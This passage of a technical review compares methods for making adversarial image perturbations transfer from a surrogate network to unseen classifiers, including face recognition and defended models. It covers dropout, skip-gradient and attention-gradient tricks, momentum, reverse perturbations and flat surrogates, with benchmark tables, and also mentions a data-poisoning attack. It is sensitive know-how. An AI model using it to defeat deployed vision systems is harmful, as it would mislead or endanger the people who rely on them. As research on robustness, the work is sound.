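The poisoning attack by Aghakhani and colleagues gained 8.5 percentage points from using three dropout masks per step instead of one. The attacker averaged the features from the three masks and then computed a single loss.

The same averaging did nothing for Convex Polytope, the older attack that Aghakhani and colleagues built on. Convex Polytope only requires the features of the poisoned images to surround those of the image to be misclassified. The newer attack requires the average of the poisoned images' features to match that image's features. A new dropout mask moves the solution of this stricter problem, and the loss varied much more from draw to draw than it did with Convex Polytope. Averaging helped only the noisier attack, which supports gradient noise as the explanation.

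In a similar comparison from the Ghost Networks experiment, an attack with ten ghosts had an average success rate of 30.7% when it used them one after another and 33.9% when it used all ten at every step. The number of ghosts was the same, so the 3.2-point gain probably came from steadier gradients. Replacing the ten ghosts at every step added another 10.4 points while still using ten gradients per step, so new masks helped more than averaging over old ones.

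Averaging over more random passes has diminishing returns. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attacked through a denoising model whose random output creates the same problem as dropout. Five passes per step worked clearly better than one, but ten added little and took much longer.

### Fixed changes to the gradient path

The skip gradient method (SGM) multiplies the gradient through each residual subnetwork F by a decay factor ρ and leaves the gradient through the skip connection unchanged. The block's derivative becomes 1 + ρF′. This scales the gradient along a route through k subnetworks by ρ^k, so the attack relies more on short routes and low-level features.

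SGM is closely related to dropout. If the attacker randomly kept each subnetwork in the backward pass with probability ρ and left the forward pass intact, F′ would be the same under every mask, and averaging over independent masks would give a product of terms 1 + ρF′. SGM computes exactly this average in a single pass, without noise. If the attacker also divided the kept gradients by ρ, as standard dropout does, the average would be the ordinary gradient and the masks would add only noise. Dropout in the forward pass requires sampling masks, because later layers respond nonlinearly to missing features.

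Linear backpropagation (LinBP) does almost the opposite of dropout. The common activation function ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, so in the backward pass it already acts as a mask, blocking the gradient through inactive units. LinBP removes this mask and passes the gradient through as if the function were linear. In residual blocks, it also rescales the subnetwork's gradient to keep it in proportion to the skip connection's.

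Zhong and Deng compared SGM with dropout on faces, running each for 1,500 iterations. Dropout weakened nine target models more than SGM did on two collections of photographs, even though Zhong and Deng had tuned SGM's decay factor on one of them. Long runs give dropout an advantage in this comparison because it uses new masks at every step, while SGM always uses the same altered surrogate.

### Vision transformers

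A vision transformer represents each patch of the image by a list of features called a token. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. In each attention layer, every token collects information from the others:

Z′ = A · (Z W_V), with A = softmax( Z W_Q (Z W_K)ᵀ / √d )

Z contains the tokens, and the W matrices contain learned weights. The attention weights A are computed from queries and keys, which are two projections of the tokens with d features each. Each entry of A is how much one token takes from another. Both A and the features Z W_V depend on Z, so the derivative has two parts, one through each.

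#### PatchOut and the skipped attention gradient

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced two changes. Pay No Attention (PNA) sets the derivative of the attention weights A to zero, which treats them as constants in the backward pass. PatchOut adds the perturbation to only 130 randomly chosen patches at each step, so the other patches stay as they are in the photograph and get no gradient from the classification loss in that step. Like the attack that erases rectangles of the perturbation, PatchOut never removes parts of the photograph.

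The two-number example shows that blocking part of a gradient helps only if that part pushes the input in a direction specific to the surrogate. The surrogate's loss contains the product ab. If the attacker ignores this product when computing the gradient for b, that gradient is always −0.6, b falls to −1 and the target's loss rises to 1.96, close to its maximum of 2. If the attacker ignores the product only in the gradient for a, b still rises to 1 and the target's loss returns to zero.

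Attention weights seem to carry such a push. Wei and colleagues divided the 12 attention layers of the transformer ViT-B/16 into three groups and blocked the attention gradient in every combination of groups. The more of this gradient they let through, the worse the attacks transferred. They argue that PNA, which blocks the gradient, also reduces interactions between patches. This is plausible because attention multiplies information from different patches, but they did not measure interactions.

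The attack's third component adds a term to the loss that rewards perturbations with a larger Euclidean norm. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, from tests of the components on 2,000 images, with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16.

| Components | Transformers | Undefended convolutional networks | Ensemble-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| PatchOut | 34.9 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
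| Norm term | 37.8 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| PNA | 42.5 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| PatchOut and norm term | 48.8 | 24.6 | 14.7 |
| PNA and norm term | 49.7 | 22.4 | 13.5 |
| All three | 59.2 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

PatchOut, the only random component, contributes least on its own. It adds more when the norm term is present, perhaps because the norm term keeps moving the patches that PatchOut masks. With PatchOut alone, a patch is updated in only about two thirds of the steps, so most pixels cannot reach the budget in ten steps of 1.6. The norm term still has a gradient on the masked patches, and it points away from the original image. If the attack takes the sign of the gradient, these patches keep moving in their current direction by a full step each time, much as they would with momentum.

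#### Token Gradient Regularization

Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) removes gradient entries by a fixed rule. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* because they suspected that extreme gradient values reflect features specific to the surrogate. At each layer, TGR finds the tokens with the highest and the lowest gradient in each channel and sets those two entries to zero. For the attention weights, it zeroes the rows and columns that contain the extremes. It also multiplies the remaining gradients by 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the component.

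The tests used four transformers as surrogates and other transformers as targets, with momentum, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16. Average success over the 28 surrogate-target pairs was 49.8% for MI-FGSM, 59.8% for SGM, 65.2% for PNA and 74.0% for TGR. SGM did not beat MI-FGSM from every surrogate. With Visformer as the surrogate, its success rate was 37.3%, compared with 42.5% for MI-FGSM.

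Zhang and colleagues attribute TGR's advantage to lower variance in the gradients inside the network. In ViT-B/16, the average variance under MI-FGSM grew from 7.5 in the layers nearest the output to 70.9 in those nearest the image. TGR reduced the 70.9 to 6.6. Much of this reduction is automatic, because multiplying a gradient by 0.25 divides its variance by 16, and a uniform change of scale has no effect on a sign step. The scaling can still matter because, as a form of SGM's decay, it leaves the gradients along the skip connections at full strength.

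Removing the extreme tokens also contributes to transfer, which improved clearly when TGR removed one token at each end instead of none. Transfer declined when TGR removed more than three, so zeroing large parts of the gradient reduces transfer even when the rule picks the parts that look least transferable.

Random masking adds little to these attacks. Zhang and colleagues also ran MI-FGSM and TGR with PatchOut. Average success on transformers, including the surrogates themselves, rose from 56.1% to 58.5% for MI-FGSM and from 77.3% to 79.4% for TGR. Wei and colleagues measured an eight-point gain for PatchOut alone, but in an attack without momentum. Momentum already averages over the masks of past steps.

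### Random and fixed changes on the same surrogate

The table compares results from the 2026 benchmark for attacks that use a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and run for ten iterations. It omits Swin because the figure for Ghost Networks is doubtful, and the comparison holds only if Ghost Networks used ResNet-50 alone. The table also includes FAUG, MUP and BPA. FAUG adds random noise to the surrogate's internal features. MUP masks the weights that matter least to the surrogate's output, instead of dropping connections at random. BPA replaces the derivatives of ReLU and of max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, with smooth versions that block less of the gradient.

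| Attack | Random? | Six undefended targets (%) | Five defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | No | 35.3 | 31.5 |
| Ghost Networks | Yes | 48.1 | 34.5 |
| SGM | No | 48.1 | 34.9 |
| MUP | No | 48.8 | 34.9 |
| LinBP | No | 50.3 | 33.2 |
| FAUG | Yes | 50.8 | 38.9 |
| BPA | No | 73.8 | 51.9 |

Ghost Networks and SGM perform about equally well, so the randomness in Ghost Networks gives no clear advantage over SGM's fixed change in a run this short. BPA, which restores gradient terms that the surrogate's layers remove, performs far better than both. This suggests that an ordinary gradient lacks useful information as well as containing misleading parts. Dropout can address only the misleading parts.

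With a ViT surrogate, TGR averages 61.7% in the benchmark, and PNA combined with PatchOut averages 53.6%. This gap of about eight points is close to the one between TGR and PNA in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

### Changing the dropout rate during the attack

A constant dropout rate may not suit every stage of an attack. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on multimodal models in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. They drew dropout rates at random below a limit that rose gradually during the attack. The attack succeeded 81.4% of the time with this schedule, compared with 72.7% to 75.8% with the alternatives.

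They reason that the attack first needs a stable direction and can use more variety later. But some of the weaker alternatives also used rising rates, so a rising rate alone does not explain the gain. Because the rates are drawn from below a limit, the attack still uses some lightly thinned surrogates until the end, much as the five-rate version of pixel dropout always includes an intact copy of the image.

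The feature-momentum attack, by contrast, worked best with a falling drop probability. But it uses masks to estimate which features matter, and its steps don't go through a thinned network. The best schedule may therefore depend on what the masks are for.

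## Other ways to limit the overfitting, and how dropout compares

Dropout is one of several ways to keep a perturbation from overfitting to a single surrogate. Other methods stabilize the direction of the attack's updates, vary the input, account for the loss at points near the image, or change the surrogate.

### Steadying the path

With momentum, each step depends on the earlier gradients as well as the new one. The early gradients come from images close to the original, where the surrogate's joint effects are still small, so they should reflect more of what different models share. In the two-number example, I-FGSM with steps of 0.25 raises the target's loss to 1.5 before it falls to zero at step 10. With momentum at μ = 1, the target's loss reaches its maximum of 2 at step 4, but it still falls to zero by step 12.

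Momentum therefore raises the peak and delays the fall, but does not prevent it. Once a has reached its limit, every new gradient pushes b upward, and the new gradients eventually outweigh the early ones. In an attack at μ = 1, the first gradient has a tenth of the total weight after ten steps and half a percent after 200. This fits the 2021 experiment by Xie and colleagues, where an attack with momentum still became weaker against defended models in long runs.

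In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to make better use of the early gradients. They attacked a ResNet-18 with I-FGSM, using T = 1 to 5 steps of size ε/T. Two steps were enough to fool the surrogate every time, but attacks with four or more steps transferred less well than one-step FGSM. They concluded that directions computed near the original image transfer better.

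One remedy is to take large steps first and small ones later. Four such schedules raised average success by only 2.7 to 3.0 percentage points, and the attacks still transferred less well than FGSM. In the steepest schedule, the first step covers about 63% of the budget, so the attack is close to FGSM with small corrections. Those corrections apparently reduce transfer overall, perhaps partly because they make the perturbation smaller.

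The final method does the opposite, taking small steps first and larger ones later. It also keeps two copies of the image. One copy, the decoy, follows ordinary I-FGSM and supplies the gradients. The other, the dual example, becomes the adversarial image and moves along the sign of the average gradient so far:

mₜ₊₁ = (t · mₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) / (t + 1)

x_dual,ₜ₊₁ = x_dual,ₜ + αₜ · sign(mₜ₊₁)

An average has the same sign as a sum, so this is momentum with μ = 1 and no normalisation, except that the gradients are computed at the decoy. The small early steps keep the decoy near the original image for longer. If ten linearly growing steps add up to 16, the decoy's pixels have moved by at most 4.4 when the attack computes the sixth gradient, compared with at most 8 if the steps were equal.

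In ten-step attacks, the method improved I-FGSM by at least 15.7 points and MI-FGSM by at least 5.5 points. The gain may be smaller for MI-FGSM because the method and momentum have much the same effect. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether success declines in longer runs.

### Varying the input

Random resizing (DI), like dropout, shows the surrogate a different version of the image at each step. Resizing moves the pixels but keeps the whole picture, while dropout removes some pixels and leaves the rest in place. Resizing should therefore be better at disrupting patterns that must line up exactly with the surrogate's filters, and dropout should be better at disrupting patterns that depend on many particular pixels. The two could complement each other, although in Zhong and Deng's face-recognition attacks dropout added much less when resizing was already in use.

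Using more random versions of the image per step helps little when the attack runs for many steps. Qin and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random resizings per step in a targeted DI-TI-MI-FGSM attack from ResNet-50. After 400 steps, this had raised the success rate only from 74.9% to 76.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 10.9% to 11.2% on Inception v3, compared with using one resizing per step. Momentum and the 400 different resizings had probably already provided most of the available averaging.

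### The worst point nearby

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) is the method behind the flat-region results described earlier. Instead of maximising the loss at the adversarial image, the attacker maximises the lowest loss in a small neighbourhood around it:

maximise over x_adv: min J(x_adv + n, y), with ‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε and ‖n‖∞ ≤ ε_n

The "reverse" perturbation n works against the attack. At each step, the attacker does the following:

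1. Start with n = 0 and take several gradient steps that lower the loss, keeping n within ε_n.
2. Compute the gradient at x_adv + n.
3. Use that gradient to update x_adv, then discard n.

The two-number example shows why the neighbourhood must be large. When a = 1, the ordinary gradient for b is a − 0.6 = 0.4, which pushes b the wrong way. If n can lower a by r, the gradient becomes 0.4 − r. At r = 0.2 it is still positive, so b still rises to 1 and the target's loss still falls to zero. At r = 0.5 the gradient is negative, and b settles near −0.6, where the target's loss is 1.6. b goes no lower because a different point in the neighbourhood then becomes the worst one.

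Large neighbourhoods also help in real attacks. Qin and colleagues tested values of ε_n from 2 to 20 and generally found higher success with larger values. They chose 12 or 16 for an attack budget of 16.

After 400 steps of untargeted I-FGSM from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, RAP raised the success rate from 34.6% to 57.0%. The table shows RAP's effect over the course of this attack and a targeted attack from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. In the late-start version, RAP begins at step 100.

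| Success rate (%) after | 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted I-FGSM with RAP | 12.3 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 57.0 |
| The same with late start | 25.7 | 36.0 | 54.1 | 56.5 | 57.2 |
| Targeted DI | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 32.0 | 30.2 |
| Targeted DI with RAP | 0.4 | 33.6 | 44.1 | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| The same with late start | 6.3 | 30.8 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.4 |

With RAP, the targeted attack keeps improving instead of declining slightly in the late steps. But RAP hurts at first because it optimizes for a high loss around an image that barely fools the surrogate, and starting it later avoids this. By step 400, the late start makes almost no difference to the untargeted attack but adds almost eight points to the targeted one.

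There is less evidence on defended models because the results cover only the end of the run. Qin and colleagues added late-start RAP to DI-TI-MI-FGSM, using four surrogates together. Success rose from 50.9% to 72.3% on IncRes-v2ens, but only from 44.1% to 44.4% on a feature-denoising model. They suggest that the denoising blocks in this model make its decision boundary smoother. They also point out that its training used perturbations as large as the attack's.

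### The average over nearby points

Other attacks use the average gradient over a neighbourhood instead of looking for its worst point. Variance tuning adds a correction to the ordinary gradient:

V(x) = average of ∇J over nearby images − ∇J(x, y)

In the version in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, adding V(x) to the gradient at x gives just the average gradient of the nearby images, much as in the 2018 VR attack. The gradient relevance attack (GRA) also samples nearby images, and it penalises pixels whose gradient changes sign from one step to the next.

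Averaging over nearby points would not help in the two-number example. The gradient for b is a − 0.6, and random changes to a that average zero leave the average gradient unchanged, so b still rises however large the noise is. RAP can reverse the sign of this gradient because it always shifts the point in the unfavourable direction, and dropout can reverse it because it shrinks the product ab more than the terms in a or b alone.

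Averaging should therefore remove rough, local fluctuations well, but it should do poorly at removing a smooth joint effect that only the surrogate has. GRA's high success rates in the benchmark suggest that rough gradients matter a lot in real networks, at least over ten steps, but they don't show whether averaging would prevent a decline after 100 steps.

### Changing the surrogate

The attacker can also choose a surrogate whose gradients transfer better. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, attacked a ResNet-50 at many points during training. Transfer peaked about a third or two thirds of the way through, then declined for nearly all targets.

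Stopping the surrogate's training early is different from stopping the attack early. Stopping the training early changes the network's weights and therefore the loss that the attacker maximises, but the attack can still run for hundreds of steps. Stopping the attack early leaves the loss unchanged and uses the perturbation from an earlier step of the same attack, which may not yet have reached the size limit.

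In the two-number example, suppose the surrogate's training had stopped earlier, when its joint term was weaker and its loss was a + 0.4ab − 0.6b. The gradient for b would be 0.4a − 0.6, which is negative for every permitted a, so the attack would end at the target's maximum however long it ran. Stopping I-FGSM early on the original surrogate gives a target loss of at most 1.5, and the attacker must know when to stop to reach it. Attacks on an early-stopped network can still overfit if that network already has a strong joint term.

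The peak in transfer depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training update moves the weights. On CIFAR-10, the standard schedule divided the rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100 of 150, and the best surrogates for all the targets came from epochs 51 to 55. When Gubri and colleagues moved this drop to other epochs, the peak moved with it. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking.

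They also found evidence against a popular explanation, that networks first learn robust features and only later learn fragile ones, which a tiny perturbation can reverse. If that were right, a network trained on data containing mostly fragile features should become a better surrogate as training goes on. But its transfer rose and fell much like that of a network trained on mostly robust features.

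The alternative explanation is sharpness in the space of weights. Two measures of it fell abruptly when the learning rate dropped, just as transfer peaked. The timing alone doesn't prove a causal link, but Gubri and colleagues also trained networks to be flat, using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM):

minimise over w: max L(w + e), with ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ

L is the training loss, w is the set of weights and e is the change to them, within a distance of ρ, that increases the loss most. This applies RAP's idea to weights instead of pixels. Setting ρ to 0.4, eight times the original 0.05, gave the best transfer. These networks classified ordinary images about as well as normally trained ones, so higher accuracy does not explain the better transfer.

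The table gives average success rates for 50-step attacks with a budget of 4. The slightly adversarially trained surrogate had learned to resist only very small perturbations.

| ResNet-50 surrogate | CIFAR-10, 9 targets (%) | ImageNet, 10 targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 57.4 | 17.7 |
| Training stopped early | 71.0 | 19.8 |
| Slight adversarial training | 63.7 | 49.9 |
| SAM with ρ = 0.4 | 86.3 | 48.7 |

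Early stopping helps a lot on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on ImageNet, which most transfer experiments use. SAM helps greatly on both. It doubles the computation needed to train the surrogate, but the attacker trains the surrogate only once, and attacking each image takes the same amount of computation as before.

### Several surrogates

The most obvious way to add variety is to attack several separately trained networks, but training and storing them takes a lot of compute and disk space. LGV avoids most of this by training one network for a few extra epochs, saving checkpoints of its weights along the way, and attacking those checkpoints in random order.

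In Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, this attack averaged 53.5%, compared with 38.7% for an attack on a single network with the checkpoints' average weights. The variety among checkpoints therefore helps beyond providing one better set of weights, but it did not prevent the decline on Inception targets described earlier.

More Bayesian Attack (MBA) draws its surrogates from an approximate posterior, a probability distribution over the weights that fit the training data well. The attacker fine-tunes once to get this distribution and can then draw as many models as needed. This matches the view of a surrogate as one draw from the networks that training might have produced. However, like checkpoints and ghosts, the drawn models share an architecture and may share its weaknesses.

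Using different architectures avoids that problem, but it did not prevent the decline on a defended target when Suya and colleagues attacked four undefended networks together.

### Whether robust surrogates transfer better

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that adversarially trained surrogates produce more transferable perturbations than ordinary ones. The study used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack perturbed 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the perturbed images, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

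| Surrogates | Ordinary targets (%) | Adversarially trained targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

The advantage is 6.3 points on ordinary targets but 34.9 points on adversarially trained ones. Much of the effect therefore comes from the similarity between the surrogate and the adversarially trained targets, which went through the same adversarial training procedure. The 13.2% also includes mistakes the targets would make on unperturbed photographs, and adversarial training usually increases those. Comparisons within a column are unaffected because the targets are the same.

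Awad and colleagues made this comparison with only one attack, MIG, a momentum attack that averages gradients at 20 brightness levels of the image. The choice of attack may matter, since Jiang and Chen found that random resizing often weakens attacks computed on adversarially trained surrogates.

Gubri and colleagues found less consistent results. Slight adversarial training nearly tripled success on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it was less effective than stopping the training early. They measured success as the error rate on images that every target initially classified correctly, and they used a quarter of Awad and colleagues' budget. A very robust surrogate may be a poor choice at such a small budget, because even a white-box attack hardly affects it.

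Robustness alone therefore does not predict how good a surrogate will be. The dataset, the budget and the target's defence also matter. Robust surrogates may help partly because adversarially trained networks tend to have flatter loss surfaces than ordinary ones.

### The 2026 ranking

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers most of these methods. Its average includes 13 models, some of which served as surrogates, so the last column below averages only the four vision transformers and five defences, which no attack in the table used as surrogates.

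| Attack | Stated surrogate | Benchmark average (%) | Nine unused models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 38.3 | 27.7 |
| Ghost Networks | Four networks | 43.9 | 30.1 |
| Random resizing (DI) | ResNet-50 | 49.6 | 39.2 |
| RAP | ResNet-50 | 53.6 | 40.0 |
| LGV | Four networks | 58.8 | 44.4 |
| Plain attack on four networks | Four networks | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| GRA | ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 59.5 |
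| MBA | Four networks | 74.1 | 63.0 |
| Maximin expected flatness | ResNet-50 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 91.2 | 87.7 |

Ghost Networks almost certainly used ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, as explained earlier, and its average includes a doubtful figure for the transformer Swin. LGV probably used ResNet-50 alone too, because it fooled Inception v3 only 80.6% of the time, while the plain attack with four surrogates fooled it 99.5% of the time. MBA fooled all four supposed surrogates at least 96.5% of the time, so its results are consistent with either one surrogate or four. MBA's lead over GRA shrinks from 6.2 points to 3.5 on the nine models not used as surrogates.

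The best methods combine several ideas. Like RAP, maximin expected flatness looks for points near the adversarial example where the attack is weak, but it samples many of them. OPS averages over many transformations and random perturbations.

The benchmark has no entry for pixel dropout. Ghost Networks is only a rough substitute, because its ResNet-50 version scales connections instead of dropping anything. The attack by Zhu and colleagues, which includes dropout among ten kinds of transformation, is closer. It averages 76.4%, but dropout accounts for only part of that figure.

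The main limitation is that the standard setting for untargeted attacks is ten iterations, which is too few to show which remedy prevents a decline after 50 or 200. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, Qin and colleagues found that adding RAP to MI-FGSM lowered the success rate after ten steps from 53.2% to 26.2%. In the benchmark, RAP beats MI-FGSM on the same pair by 63.0% to 37.4%, so it probably ran for more than ten iterations there.

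The existing long runs do not settle the ranking either. Xie and colleagues tested pixel dropout for 200 steps on ensemble-trained models, where the attack without dropout became less successful. Qin and colleagues tested RAP for 400 steps, but only on undefended models.

### Cost and combinations

A fair ranking would also account for computation. Wang and colleagues urge researchers to report it, but they leave it out of their own tables. Momentum, random resizing and dropout at a single rate each need one gradient per step, and dropout at five rates needs five. RAP needs seven with the settings for untargeted I-FGSM and nine with those for most other attacks. An attack on four networks needs four, one from each network.

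The extra computation does not explain RAP's advantage over I-FGSM. From ResNet-50 to Inception v3, RAP succeeds 48.3% of the time after 100 steps, which take 700 gradient computations. I-FGSM used 400 gradient computations in its full run, and its success rate at the end was 34.6% and had not risen since step 100. However, RAP is a poor choice for an attacker limited to ten gradient computations, while momentum and random resizing already help with that few.

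Methods that act on different things should combine well. Qin and colleagues tested this by combining Ghost Networks with late-start RAP in a targeted attack from ResNet-50 to Inception v3. The success rate was 10.9% with DI-TI-MI-FGSM alone, 24.9% with Ghost Networks added, 33.2% with RAP added, and 49.7% with both. The combined gain of 38.8 points slightly exceeds the 36.3-point sum of the separate gains, so Ghost Networks' random changes inside the surrogate and RAP's search for flat regions of the input evidently correct at least partly different errors.

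The benefit of a flat surrogate overlaps more with that of ghost networks. The table shows Gubri and colleagues' average ImageNet success rates for attacks computed on a normally trained ResNet-50 and on one trained with SAM at ρ = 0.4.

| Attack | Normal surrogate (%) | Flat surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17.7 | 48.7 |
| Momentum | 26.8 | 59.6 |
| Ghost Networks | 27.8 | 52.8 |
| Random resizing | 47.0 | 72.5 |
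| LGV | 53.5 | 54.7 |

Ghosts add 10.1 points on the normal surrogate but only 4.1 on the flat one, while momentum adds 9.1 and 10.9 respectively. A flat network behaves much the same when its weights or connections change slightly, so its ghosts probably vary less. LGV also gains little, perhaps because its extra training undoes some of the flatness. Pixel dropout changes the input instead of the connections, so it might keep more of its benefit on a flat surrogate.
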